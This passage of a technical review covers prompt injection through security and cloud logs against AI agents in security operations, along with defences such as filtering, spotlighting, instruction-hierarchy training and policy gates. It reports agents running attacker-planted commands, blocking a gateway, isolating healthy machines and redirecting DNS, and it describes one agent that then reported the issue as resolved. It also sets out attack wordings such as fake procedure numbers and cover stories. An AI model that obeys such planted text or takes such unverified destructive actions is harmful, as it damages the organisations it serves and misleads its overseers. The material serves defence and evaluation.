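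Data can also leak through an approved site if the attacker can read what the agent sends there. For example, some services that scan suspicious web addresses publish every address they receive. If an organisation approves one of these services for reputation checks, any data the agent includes in an address may become public. Whoever maintains the list of approved sites should check who can read what each site receives, as well as whether the site is reputable.

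## Attacks on agents that can act on the network

An agent that can change systems may act on a wrong verdict and cause damage before anyone has read the verdict. Suppose the log analyser can block addresses at the firewall, and the attacker uses the User-Agent of the directory traversal request to claim falsely that the request came from the organisation's gateway, the device that connects its network to the internet. If the agent treats this as true and blocks the gateway, it cuts the organisation off from the internet.

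### Harm through the defender's own tools

Scripts that block addresses automatically have long had a version of this weakness, because an attacker who can forge a source address can make them block it. If a language model decides which addresses to block, the attacker may only need to put a sentence in an unrelated log field.

| Tool | Use in a real incident | Possible misuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
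| Block an address | Cut off an intruder | Block the gateway or a partner's network | Staff or customers lose their connection |
| Isolate a machine | Contain an infection | Isolate a healthy server | Its services stop, and the infected machine stays connected |
| Reset or disable an account | Lock out a thief with a stolen password | Lock out an administrator | Fewer people can respond to the attack |
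| Change permissions or settings | Repair a fault | Widen an account's permissions or redirect a domain | The attacker gains access or receives the organisation's traffic |

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a 2026 survey of agents that run networks, argues that failures of integrity often matter more in operations than failures of confidentiality, because an agent can reason faithfully from its evidence and still act wrongly if the evidence is false.

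In April 2026, OODA Loop's *Adversaries hijacked AI security tools at 90+ organizations* reported that the autonomous SOC agents then on sale could rewrite firewall rules, which none of the AI tools that attackers compromised in 2025 could do. According to the brief, attackers had not yet exploited this ability in production at scale. The evidence on such attacks therefore comes from experiments.

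### LogJack and repair instructions in cloud logs

*LogJack* measured how often agents run commands that an attacker has written into logs. Its author, Harsh Shah, stored 42 test cases in Amazon's cloud, 32 of them attacks and 10 harmless. In April 2026, Shah gave the cases to eight models that acted as cloud debugging assistants, with three tools for reading data and two for running commands. Software intercepted every command, so nothing changed.

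Each attack case hid an instruction among realistic log content. An agent that followed it would have given an account wider permissions, sent data out, changed a setting, created new resources or run the attacker's program. Some cases presented the instruction as an override. Others imitated an operations manual and cited a made-up procedure number, or split the instruction across several lines.

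Thirteen of the 32 attacks were in ordinary application logs. The rest were in error reports, software build output, records of account activity and the logs of small cloud programs. An outsider can often get text into an error message, but would usually have to contribute code or a software component to influence build output. The results therefore average over attackers with different levels of access.

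Every model faced every attack five times, making 160 trials. Shah counted a trial as a hijack if the agent's first dangerous command matched the injected one word for word, and as influence if the agent ran any dangerous command at all. The table gives the hijack and influence rates, the hijack rate after Shah told the agent not to execute fixes, the rate of dangerous commands on the harmless cases, and how often the model detected the injection.

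| Model | Hijack | Influence | Hijack when told not to execute | Dangerous command on harmless cases | Injection detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% | 10% |
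| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% | 72% |

Several of these models were less safe than their hijack rates alone would suggest. Sonnet 4.6 never ran the attacker's command, but in 19.4% of trials it ran dangerous commands of its own while investigating or repairing the supposed fault. It ran no dangerous commands on the harmless cases, which suggests that the injected text caused them.

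Opus 4.6, by contrast, ran dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless cases than on attacks, so most of its influence rate could be ordinary behaviour. Only the word-for-word hijacks are clearly due to the attacker. The comparison is rough for every model because the ten harmless cases are different logs rather than clean controls for the attack cases. Shah also used unvalidated text patterns to identify dangerous commands.

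Llama's 44% on harmless cases is a problem even without an attacker. Some of these cases were reports of resolved incidents that listed the steps taken, and Shah used them to test whether a model would repeat old repairs. An agent that treats any command in a log as an order could undo a later fix or restart a working service.

#### Noticing an attack and resisting it

Shah concludes that a high detection rate does not prevent a model from running commands, but the totals for the Claude models don't quite prove this. In 160 trials, Sonnet 4.6 detected the injection 115 times and ran a dangerous command 31 times. Because these add up to less than 160, it may never have done both in the same trial. The same is possible for Opus 4.6.

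A team can't use the warnings in an agent's output to estimate how often the agent is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified one injected command as suspicious and removed the web address that would have received stolen data, but it ran the rest of the command, which changed a production setting. Models also avoided harm without detecting the injection. Qwen3 Coder Next detected it in only 14 trials but ran no dangerous command in 94. A program that halts the agent only after a warning would therefore miss many attacks. Shah also ran commercial filters, which missed nearly all of the cases.

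#### Telling the agent not to execute anything

Adding one sentence that asked the agent to report its findings without carrying out any repairs cut GPT-4o's hijack rate from 52.5% to zero. With that sentence, no model ran a dangerous command on the harmless cases, but Llama still ran the attacker's command in 30% of trials.

The sentence is easy to add, and an agent meant only to investigate should have it, but it can't be used with an agent that is supposed to make repairs automatically. It also leaves the tools available, and the attacker's text may override it. An organisation that doesn't want repairs can remove the tools that make them, which would have protected Llama too.

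Shah also tried the opposite, a prompt that told the agent to apply fixes directly. In the six cases where the attacker aimed to run their own program, GPT-4o complied in 28 of 30 trials, up from 22 under the ordinary prompt. Llama's count fell from 29 to 19, and nobody has explained why. Neither Claude model ran such a program under any of the three prompts.

### The same model under a different attack

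Sonnet 4.6 was not hijacked in any of its 160 trials. Shah's margin of error puts the true hijack rate below 2.3%, but this treats all the trials as independent. Repeated trials of one case can all have the same outcome. For example, GPT-4o resisted one of the obvious attacks in all five trials and followed one of the disguised attacks in all five. If repeats added no information, Sonnet 4.6's result would amount to 0 of 32 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

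Even that figure applies only to attacks like Shah's. In Tenet's attack through Cloudflare's firewall logs, injected text succeeded in nine of ten attempts against Claude Code running the same model. These figures are Tenet's own, repeated by SecurityWeek and SC Media. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

In a demonstration, another coding agent, Cursor, could read the firewall's records and change settings at Cloudflare. The injected text imitated a security scanner's report of a fault in the organisation's DNS settings, which tell browsers and mail servers where to find a domain. To fix the supposed fault, Cursor changed the DNS records so that the attacker could receive the organisation's web and email traffic. According to SecurityWeek, the agent then reported the issue as resolved.

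Several differences could explain the gap between zero and 90%. Shah wrote one set of attacks and used it on every model. Tenet could revise its wording, and describes a laboratory test in which one AI agent attacked another and learned from each refusal what wording the target would accept. Claude Code's system prompt and tools also differ from those in Shah's test, and Tenet has a commercial interest in reporting a high number. Even so, a score of zero on a fixed benchmark shows resistance only to the texts in that benchmark.

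SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies, with a Cloudflare setup that might be open to this attack. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment with similar results for agents that keep IT systems running. Crafted requests planted misleading monitoring data, and the agents that read it compromised the groups of servers they were managing.

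### OpenSec and unnecessary containment

Agents can also do harm by acting too readily. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) simulated incidents in which an attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen login, moves to other machines and tries to steal data. A language model played the attacker within fixed rules. The defending agent had 15 steps in which to search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate machines, block domains, reset accounts and submit a report. Barnes scored the agent's actions and ignored the claims about them in its report.

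Four models each worked through 40 incidents. The table shows how often they took any containment action, how often they contained at least one wrong target, and the second figure as a share of the first.

| Model | Contained something | Contained a wrong target | Wrong target, if it contained anything | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 4.1 |
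| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 |

Barnes describes Sonnet 4.5 as partially calibrated because it investigated for longer and made fewer mistakes overall. It made fewer mistakes mostly because it acted in fewer incidents. When it did act, it hit a wrong target about as often as DeepSeek 3.2. This restraint still benefits an organisation by keeping its servers running, but Barnes's scoring didn't penalise missed attacks, so the test doesn't show how much harm the restraint caused.

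When they acted, all four models identified the real threat but also contained innocent targets. For every ten correct containment actions, they took about four wrong ones. The agents looked up trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5% to 54.2% of containment actions. Barnes's prompt listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged the agents to try them. However, Barnes noticed during development that agents were less willing to contain anything when the test records lacked realistic details about their source. A crude simulation could therefore make an agent look more cautious than it would be in real use.

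Every scenario contained injected text, so there was no clean control for testing whether the text caused these mistakes. The agents might have isolated just as many healthy machines without it. Running the same 40 incidents with the injected text removed would test this.

Barnes separately measured how often agents obeyed the injected text. The study counted a violation when an agent called a tool with a detail, such as a domain or machine name, that had appeared only in that text. Violation rates for crude overrides were 0% to 7%, depending on the model. The rates were 15% to 25% for text phrased to fit the incident and 0% to 10% for complex text with several steps or languages.

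This definition can both overcount and undercount violations. Merely searching the logs for a domain the attacker had mentioned would count as a violation, although the search might be good practice. If the attacker persuaded an agent to leave an infected machine alone, that might not count, because the agent would have made no suspicious call. With no more than 40 incidents per model, the difference between 15% and 25% is also only about four incidents, too few to rank the models on this measure.

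### Actuator hijacking

In a 2026 case study, Nguyen tested the complete path from log to model to firewall on a working detection-and-response system, and claims to be the first to do so. Nguyen calls the attack "actuator hijacking", where the actuator is whatever carries out the model's decision. The attacker has no access to the SOC and only needs to cause activity that a monitored machine will log.

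Nguyen ran eight scenarios from four categories of attack. Without a defence, the attacker hijacked the system in three scenarios, and in one of these the system blocked its own network gateway. With the full defence, the attacker hijacked it in none. The defence is a form of policy gate that requires every detail of a privileged action, such as the address to block, to come from a trusted field of the log record and never from the model's free-text reasoning.

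Zero out of eight is weak evidence on its own. If *p* is the true chance that an attack gets past the defence, and the scenarios are independent, then

```
P(no hijack in 8 scenarios) = (1 − p)⁸

p = 0.30:   0.70⁸ ≈ 0.058
```

Zero hijacks in eight scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%, the usual 95% upper limit. A defence that failed 30% of the time would still get a perfect score in about one such test out of 17. To rule out a rate above 5% with the same confidence, Nguyen would need 59 scenarios with no hijacks. The undefended rate is also imprecise, since three hijacks in eight scenarios is compatible with anything from about 9% to 76%.

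These calculations treat the scenarios as a random sample of possible attacks, although somebody chose them. Nguyen also acknowledges that the study covers only one model and one deployment. The way the defence works is a better argument for it, because ordinary code can refuse an address that came from the wrong source, however persuasive the injected text is. Hijacks were counted after the defence had checked the action, so their number does not imply that the injected text stopped misleading the model.

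### Severity ratings that trigger actions

An organisation can give a model power over its network without giving it any tools. If a script isolates every machine that the model rates as critical, an attacker can control which machines are isolated just by changing the model's ratings.

In *StateFence*, Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) planted misleading text in alerts, logs, tickets and other evidence. They then asked four models to rate severity in 64 such cases and recommend responses in another 64. Without a defence, the models failed 27% to 56% of the severity ratings but only 6% to 12.5% of the response recommendations.

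Both ranges include mistakes the models would have made anyway. For severity ratings, the researchers also ran each case without the planted text, and found that the text turned a correct rating into a wrong one in 19% to 25% of cases. The total failure rate for recommendations was lower than that, even with ordinary mistakes included, so the planted text affected recommendations less than severity ratings in this experiment.

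The scoring partly explains this. A rating had to match the correct label exactly, whereas a recommendation passed if it contained at least one suitable action and nothing unsafe. In a separate check, requiring two suitable actions cut the success rate without defences from 89.1% to 82.8%. The models were also limited to a list of allowed actions, while Shah's agents could run any command. A short list probably limits what injected text can make a model do, though no experiment here varied only the list.

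When a team connects a model to existing automation, protecting the model's rating is as important as protecting the tools. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares scored recommendations that nobody carried out, so their figures don't measure how often a real agent would isolate the wrong machine.

### Wording, model choice and newer models

In both *LogJack* and OpenSec, injected instructions worked better when they were written as plausible operational language. GPT-4o ignored the obvious override but followed the instruction that cited a made-up procedure number. Devstral 2 123B justified running an injected command on the grounds that the logs documented the solution. A repair agent's job is to find a fault and apply the documented fix, so following text that looks like a documented fix is normal behaviour for it. Pandey and Bhujang saw the same pattern in verdicts.

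Results in Shah's test depended heavily on the choice of model. In OpenSec, the models differed much more in how readily they took containment actions than in how often they followed well-phrased injected text. Nguyen's case study used only one model, so it provides no evidence about model choice. In all three, an agent treated an attacker's statement in a log as grounds for action.

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests. Canale (2026) tested a newer one, Gemini 4, in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. However, the model's task was to close alerts or pass them to an analyst, and it could not contain threats. Canale simulated a large company's network and added text to fields that an attacker controls, such as a command line, a User-Agent or the written justification for a request.

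Fixed instructions, such as an order to classify the activity as benign, changed none of Gemini 4's decisions. Canale then used another model as the attacker, which wrote a cover story for each attack and tried again after receiving Gemini 4's verdict. Without any injected text, Gemini 4 had wrongly closed 4 of the 28 attacks. The cover stories made it close 17% of the other 24 on the first attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that figure.

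An older and cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, did considerably worse. It closed 19 of 46 attacks unprompted. When given cover stories, it closed 22% of the rest at the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. The successful texts were ordinary workplace excuses. One described a debugging tool as approved for an urgent repair, and another included a ticket number in a justification.

The improvement is encouraging but rests on few cases, since 17% of 24 attacks is four. Canale's attacker also saw every verdict. An outsider sending web requests normally would not, but might infer a verdict from whether the SOC responds. These results cover one way to defeat an agent with tools, which is to make it close an alert and so prevent the containment that should have followed. Finding out whether a good cover story could also make Gemini 4 isolate a healthy server would take a test with live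 containment tools and a clean control for every case.

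## Filtering, marking and model training as defences

Five kinds of defence are meant to keep a model from obeying injected text. They apply to a request in this order: software cleans the log fields, a classifier looks for injected text, the prompt marks the remaining text as untrusted, the model's training teaches it to ignore instructions in that text, and ordinary code limits the form of the answer. Each can lower the attack success rate but can also fail without visible signs.

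### Cleaning fields at ingestion

Cleaning changes a field's content before the model reads it. Software can delete invisible characters, shorten long values or remove text that imitates the prompt's markers. It can also replace the whole value with an entry from a fixed list, so a User-Agent becomes "Chrome on Windows" or "unrecognised". This last method is the strongest because it removes all of the attacker's wording.

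A filter can remove only strings that genuine log records have no reason to contain, so that almost no useful data is lost. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) puts special separators between the developer's instructions and the data, and filters those separators out of the data so that an outsider can't forge them. But ordinary sentences pass through unchanged, including any that contain malicious instructions.

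Broader cleaning can destroy evidence. If software removed the dots and slashes from the directory traversal request, the theft of the account list would look like a normal download. Reducing the User-Agent to a browser name can also hide an attack from the model. In 2021, attackers exploited Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library, by putting malicious text in fields such as this one.

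The SIEM should therefore keep the original record and give the model a cleaned copy. The copy can include facts that ordinary code works out, such as "unrecognised User-Agent, 214 characters". These facts show the model that something is odd without repeating the attacker's words.

It is harder to notice when cleaning removes too much text than when it removes too little. A tester can see leftover injected text in the finished prompt, but an attack missed because its evidence was removed gets the same "benign" label as a harmless visit. A team can check for this by running known attacks, without injected text, through the analyser with and without cleaning. If the model detects an attack only in the original records, the cleaning removed evidence the model needed.

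### Classifiers that look for injected text

A classifier, in this setting, is a model trained to distinguish injected text from ordinary text. It scores each input, and the surrounding software flags or blocks any input that scores above a threshold. Cloud providers sell ready-made filters of this kind.

*LogJack* includes the most relevant test of filtering. While Shah's agents worked through the cloud logs, the test software passed every tool result to four filters. The filters recorded what they detected but blocked nothing, so they did not affect the agents' behaviour.

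| Filter | Attack cases flagged | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield (Microsoft) | 1 of 32 | The flagged case contained an obvious override |
| Model Armor (Google) | 0 of 32 | |
| DeBERTa classifier (ProtectAI, open source) | 1 of 32 | Also flagged one of the 10 harmless cases |
| Bedrock filter (Amazon) | Not applicable | Does not inspect tool results |

Thirty-two cases is a small sample, but the result is hard to attribute to chance. Even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, Azure's filter would catch only about 16% of attacks like these. ProtectAI's classifier flagged a larger share of the harmless cases than of the attacks.

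Shah reports that the filters flagged the same injected text when it arrived without the surrounding log, but gives no figures for this comparison. Shah calls the log's effect "contextual camouflage". In Shah's account, classifiers learn mainly from direct commands to ignore earlier instructions. Timestamps, severity levels and service names make a passage look like routine operations, and a reference to a made-up procedure makes a command look like a documented repair.

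That is plausible, but length might explain some of the effect. A short injected passage may add little to the score of a long input, whatever the rest of the input contains. Replacing the rest of the input with ordinary prose of the same length would separate the two explanations.

Shah reported the results to Google and Microsoft. Google replied that bypasses of its safety filters are "not in scope, regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is" for its bug bounty programme. The paper records no reply from Microsoft. Amazon's filter received no score because it never examined the relevant text, which is arguably worse than a low score for a customer who switched it on and assumed that it covered logs fetched through tools. Shah works for Amazon but did the study independently.

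Azure's filter caught only one case, which GPT-4o resisted on its own in all five trials, so blocking it would not have prevented any hijacks of that model. A filter adds protection only if it catches attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and a detection rate alone doesn't measure this.

False alarms are the classifier's main drawback in ordinary use. If a log analyser reads 100,000 records a day and the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of them, somebody has to check 500 extra records a day. Security logs are especially hard to classify because they are full of commands and attack strings even when nobody is addressing a model.

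If the software silently drops flagged records, an attacker could hide an intrusion by making the record of it look like an injection. Sending flagged records to a person avoids this but creates more work.

If a classifier raises no alerts, it may be missing every injection, or there may be none to find. A team can check which is true by regularly submitting known test injections inside realistic log records. All of the filters in Shah's comparison would have looked effective if they had been tested on the injected text alone.

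### Marking untrusted text

Text that passes the filters goes into the prompt, where the developer can mark it as untrusted. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) tested three ways of doing this. In each, the system prompt explained the marking and told the model not to obey any instructions in the marked text. The table gives results for GPT-3.5 Turbo when it summarised documents containing injected text.

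| Marking | What the software does | Attack success rate | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pastes in the document unchanged | About 50% to 60% | None |
| Delimiters | Puts a symbol before and after the document | About half the undefended rate | Not reported |
| Datamarking | Replaces every space with a special character | 3.1% | No loss on four language benchmarks |
| Encoding | Rewrites the document in a code such as base64, which uses only letters, digits and a few symbols | 0% | Serious loss with GPT-3.5 Turbo, little with GPT-4 |

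A warning in the system prompt without marking made almost no difference to this model. Hines and colleagues advise against relying on delimiters, because an attacker who learns which symbols the developer uses can insert them too. They recommend using at least datamarking, and encoding for the most capable models.

The zero attack success rate for encoding may overstate the protection it gives. GPT-3.5 Turbo was bad at reading encoded text, so it may have resisted some attacks simply because it could not decode them. Decoding mistakes also occurred occasionally, and in a log a single wrong digit can lead the analyst to investigate the wrong machine.

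Datamarking, which replaces spaces in text with a marker, suits emails better than logs. A requested web address contains no spaces, so injected text in that field would remain unmarked. Hines and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with program code and suggest encoding instead.

Later work at Google avoided this problem by inserting a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this made the model less likely to obey injected instructions. But further experiments suggested that the markers worked mainly by breaking up an attack's trigger words, so the model no longer recognised them as instructions. The researchers expect the markers to give weaker protection in some languages.

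This differs from the original explanation, that continuous marking lets the model identify where text came from. If marking works by disrupting commands while leaving the meaning clear enough to summarise, a false statement in a log that an administrator approved the activity should also remain clear, and could still affect the verdict. Hines and colleagues did not test such statements. Their 1,000 documents all contained variations of one attack, an instruction to forget the task and answer with a single keyword. In the Watchtower study of log verdicts, tags with a warning greatly reduced the effect of false approvals on labels but barely reduced it on summaries.

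Marking can fail visibly by leaving marker characters in a summary, which stop an analyst from searching for a copied address or filename. A successful attack leaves no visible sign, because the wrong verdict looks like any other.

### Training models to rank instructions

Marking alone relies on how an existing model responds to the marks, which training can change. In StruQ, an early attempt at such training, Chen and colleagues started with models that had not yet learned to follow instructions and trained them on examples divided into a prompt part and a data part. Some examples had an extra instruction in the data, which the models were trained to ignore.

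With the defence in place, every hand-written attack tested succeeded less than 2% of the time, and the quality of the models' ordinary answers fell little or not at all. Automated attacks were more successful. Against the Llama model, the defence cut one attack's success rate from 97% to 9%, but another's only from 97% to 58%. The second attack needs access to the model's internal calculations, which an outsider normally lacks. An organisation that runs a freely downloadable model is more exposed to this attack, because the attacker can download the model too.

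*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from two levels to the ranking of developer, user and tool text that vendors now use. OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones, such as a user's request for an answer in Spanish, and to ignore it or refuse if it doesn't. They trained the model to ignore every instruction in web pages and tool output.

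The model was trained to give the same answer when attacks were inserted into search results as it would have given without them. For a log analyser, that would mean giving a record with injected text the same verdict as its clean control. This is close to what a secure analyser needs, but the attacks in the training data were instructions rather than false claims.

The trained model resisted several attacks it had not seen in training. For example, its resistance to jailbreaks, in which a user tries to talk a model out of its safety rules, improved by more than 30%. The training also caused some over-refusal, where the model ignored or declined harmless requests.

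If a SOC's model behaves as though injected text were absent, it may leave the text out of its report, even though an attempt to manipulate the analyser is important evidence about the visitor. Newer models often mention such text, as both Claude models did in *LogJack*.

#### Giving logs the right role

According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI used the instruction hierarchy in GPT-4o mini, the model that Pandey and Bhujang later tested on logs. This may explain why crude overrides never changed that model's labels, though false approvals often did.

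The test software may have contributed by pasting the logs into the user's message, which ranks above tool output. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that training teaches a model to give text more influence when it arrives in a privileged role, so software that puts logs in such a role also gives more influence to any text an attacker has planted in them. Ordinary training data strengthens this tendency, because in most recorded conversations the model follows the system prompt and the user's requests. A developer should therefore pass logs to the model as tool output and check the role in the captured prompt.

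*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training with a five-level ranking of instructions, where earlier published methods stopped at three or four, and treats violations at the top of the ranking as more severe. The extra levels would help an agent that receives instructions from several sources, but they don't solve the problem within a log record, where a trustworthy timestamp and an untrustworthy User-Agent normally arrive in the same role.

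### What developers' robustness figures measure

Developers now publish prompt-injection results for their newest models, and the figures have improved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers an internal test and one by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 come from its system card, which Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes, and from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Earlier Claude results appear in VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* and in another VentureBeat article about Opus 4.6. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's own published results.

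| Model | Who measured it | Tasks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Agents reading third-party content | 0.21% per query |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, reported by OpenAI | Coding, tool use, computer use | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, reported by OpenAI | Coding, tool use, computer use | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, reported by Anthropic | General prompt-injection test | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
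| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Web browsing | 31.5% per attempt without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Coding | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Operating a graphical interface | 78.6% within 200 attempts without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan | Prompt-injection benchmark | 2.3% within 15 attempts |
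| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan | Prompt-injection benchmark | 94.3% within 15 attempts |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card.

None of these descriptions mentions security or network logs. OpenAI reports results from Gray Swan tests, which measure whether injected text can make an agent take a harmful action, such as stealing data, destroying it or sending money. An agent that queries a SIEM somewhat resembles the agents in the tool-use tests. But a model that labels an intrusion harmless takes none of these actions, so a low rate in these tests doesn't show that it resists suppression. In Canale's experiment, Gemini 4 ignored every fixed instruction in the logs but still closed some real attacks after reading an ordinary workplace excuse.

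The setting can matter more than the choice of model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in Anthropic's coding test, but attacks through a graphical interface usually succeeded within 200 attempts. In *LogJack* the same model ran the attacker's command in 8.8% of trials, so its coding result did not predict its behaviour with logs.

OpenAI measured its 0.21% with GPT-Red, the same automated attacker it used to train Astra. A model will probably do best against the kind of attacker it trained with, and Gray Swan's attacks gave a higher figure. Part of the difference, though, is that Gray Swan's figure allows 15 attempts. If Opus 5's 0.2%, for example, applied independently to each attempt, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, close to the 2.0% in Anthropic's card.

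Figures from different cards are also hard to compare. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 20.0% within 15 attempts in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's, although both rely on Gray Swan's attacks. The two companies may have selected different attacks or used different model settings. The gap of seven percentage points is larger than many of the gaps between rival models, so a buyer should compare models only within one set of results.

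Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* makes this easier by running the same tests on many models and keeping the test items private, so that developers can't train on them. The results suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal, since open-weight models, which an organisation can run on its own machines, generally did worse than closed ones. A security team may still prefer an open-weight model because its logs would stay on those machines. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, also warned that attackers increasingly use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. Logs contain many legitimate passages of that kind.

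Small models appeal to teams because they cost less, and triage involves many short, repetitive tasks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) describes Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model for such work. In Anthropic's tests against attackers who adapt, its resistance to hidden commands largely matched that of the company's strongest models. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly in tasks that involve a graphical interface, which a log analyser may not need. A small model is therefore not necessarily a weak point, but a team would still have to test the one it uses on logs.

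### Restricting output to fixed labels

Developers can list the model's permitted outputs, such as "benign", "suspicious" and "malicious", and use ordinary code to prevent or reject any others.

Limiting the model's answer to a fixed set of labels works well against data leaks. A choice among three labels carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information, so one answer can't contain a password or a link. The limit also keeps the attacker's wording, such as a false contact address or bad advice, out of the report. A refusal or an unfinished answer breaks the format, which makes some overload attacks easy to detect.

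Restricting the model to fixed labels does little against suppression, because "benign" has to be one of the permitted answers. In the Watchtower study, false approvals still changed a third of the labels under this restriction. A label also doesn't show what influenced the model's answer, whereas a summary might have mentioned the supposed approval and given an analyst something to check.

Analysts also lose explanations, expressions of doubt and anything the designers did not foresee. Adding an "unable to decide" label recovers part of this, but attackers could then try to trigger that label to fill the team's queue. A program can also attach the original record to each label, so that an analyst who doubts the verdict can check the evidence.

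### Attackers who adapt

Many published defences have failed against attackers who adapted to them. According to *LogJack*, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive attacks got past all eight defences they tested.

Supporters of these layers can reply that most attackers put in limited effort, and that even an imperfect layer makes an attack harder. Safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8's browser agent from 31.5% to 0.5%, for example, and StruQ stopped nearly all hand-written attacks. Vendors combine layers for the same reason. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses Spotlighting alongside hardened system prompts and Prompt Shields.

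An outsider who attacks through logs normally can't see the model's verdict, which makes it harder to adapt the attack unless the organisation uses a product that anyone can buy and practise on.

How much a second layer adds depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. Suppose a model follows 5% of injected instructions and a classifier misses 40% of them. If the two failures are unrelated, 2% of attacks succeed (0.40 × 5%). But the instructions that the classifier misses are likely to be well disguised, and the model may follow 12% of those. Then 4.8% of attacks succeed (0.40 × 12%), barely fewer than the 5% that succeed without the classifier. Azure's filter, for example, caught an attack that GPT-4o already resisted. Measuring each layer separately and multiplying the results can therefore make a system look much safer than it is.

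Even a filter that catches only crude attempts can be useful if the SOC treats each detection as an alert. A sentence addressed to a language model rarely appears in a User-Agent field for innocent reasons. The record shows when it arrived and, subject to the limits on source addresses, where it came from. An analyst can then examine that visitor's other requests, including any that contain no injected text.

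## System designs that limit what injected text can do

Filters, marking and training make a log analyser less likely to obey injected text, but some attacks still get through. Developers can design the system so that these attacks do little harm. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, but developers can build an agent for one job and leave out the abilities it doesn't need.

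The table compares eight designs by the attacker's aim they block, their main cost and what a defender has to trust.

| Design | Aim it blocks | Main cost | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts the model cannot close | Suppression of attacks that match a detection rule | People still have to handle those alerts | The rules and whoever maintains them |
| Facts copied from parsed fields | Altered facts in a report | Each log format needs a parser | The parser and the system that wrote the field |
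| One model reads, another component holds the tools | Harmful actions chosen by log text | More model calls and fewer completed tasks | The code between them |
| Action arguments of known provenance | Harmful actions against a target named in log text | Some legitimate actions fail | The provenance labels |
| Policy gate | Actions that break a rule or lack approval | Somebody has to keep the records current | The approval and asset records |
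| Least privilege | Leaks and harmful actions outside the agent's rights | Some investigations stop early | The access-control system |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Most data leaks to outsiders | Somebody has to maintain a list of sites | The approved sites |
| Human approval | Harmful actions that a person recognises | Delay and fatigue | The information on the approver's screen |

### Alerts the model cannot close

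A conventional detection rule compares a record with a fixed pattern. A rule for directory traversal, for example, checks for dots and slashes in the requested address, so a sentence in the User-Agent has no effect on it. If the model can comment on the resulting alert but can't close it or lower its severity, injected text can't suppress the alert.

The drawback is that the model no longer shortens the alert queue, which is a main reason for using one. A busy SOC can't keep every alert open for human review, so the team has to choose a small set of rules that detect serious attacks and rarely raise false alarms. A directory traversal rule, for example, could also require a status code of 200, which would skip many failed attempts.

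An attacker might respond by triggering a protected rule thousands of times to hide one successful request among the alerts. Code can group these alerts by source address and status code without using the model. Rules also cover only attacks that somebody has anticipated, so they don't protect the model's verdict on a new kind of attack.

Software can close a protected alert if a trusted record shows that the cause was harmless. For example, a calendar of scheduled security tests could list the testers' network addresses and working hours. Because harmless triggers are common, such records might save a good deal of work without relying on the model's judgement.

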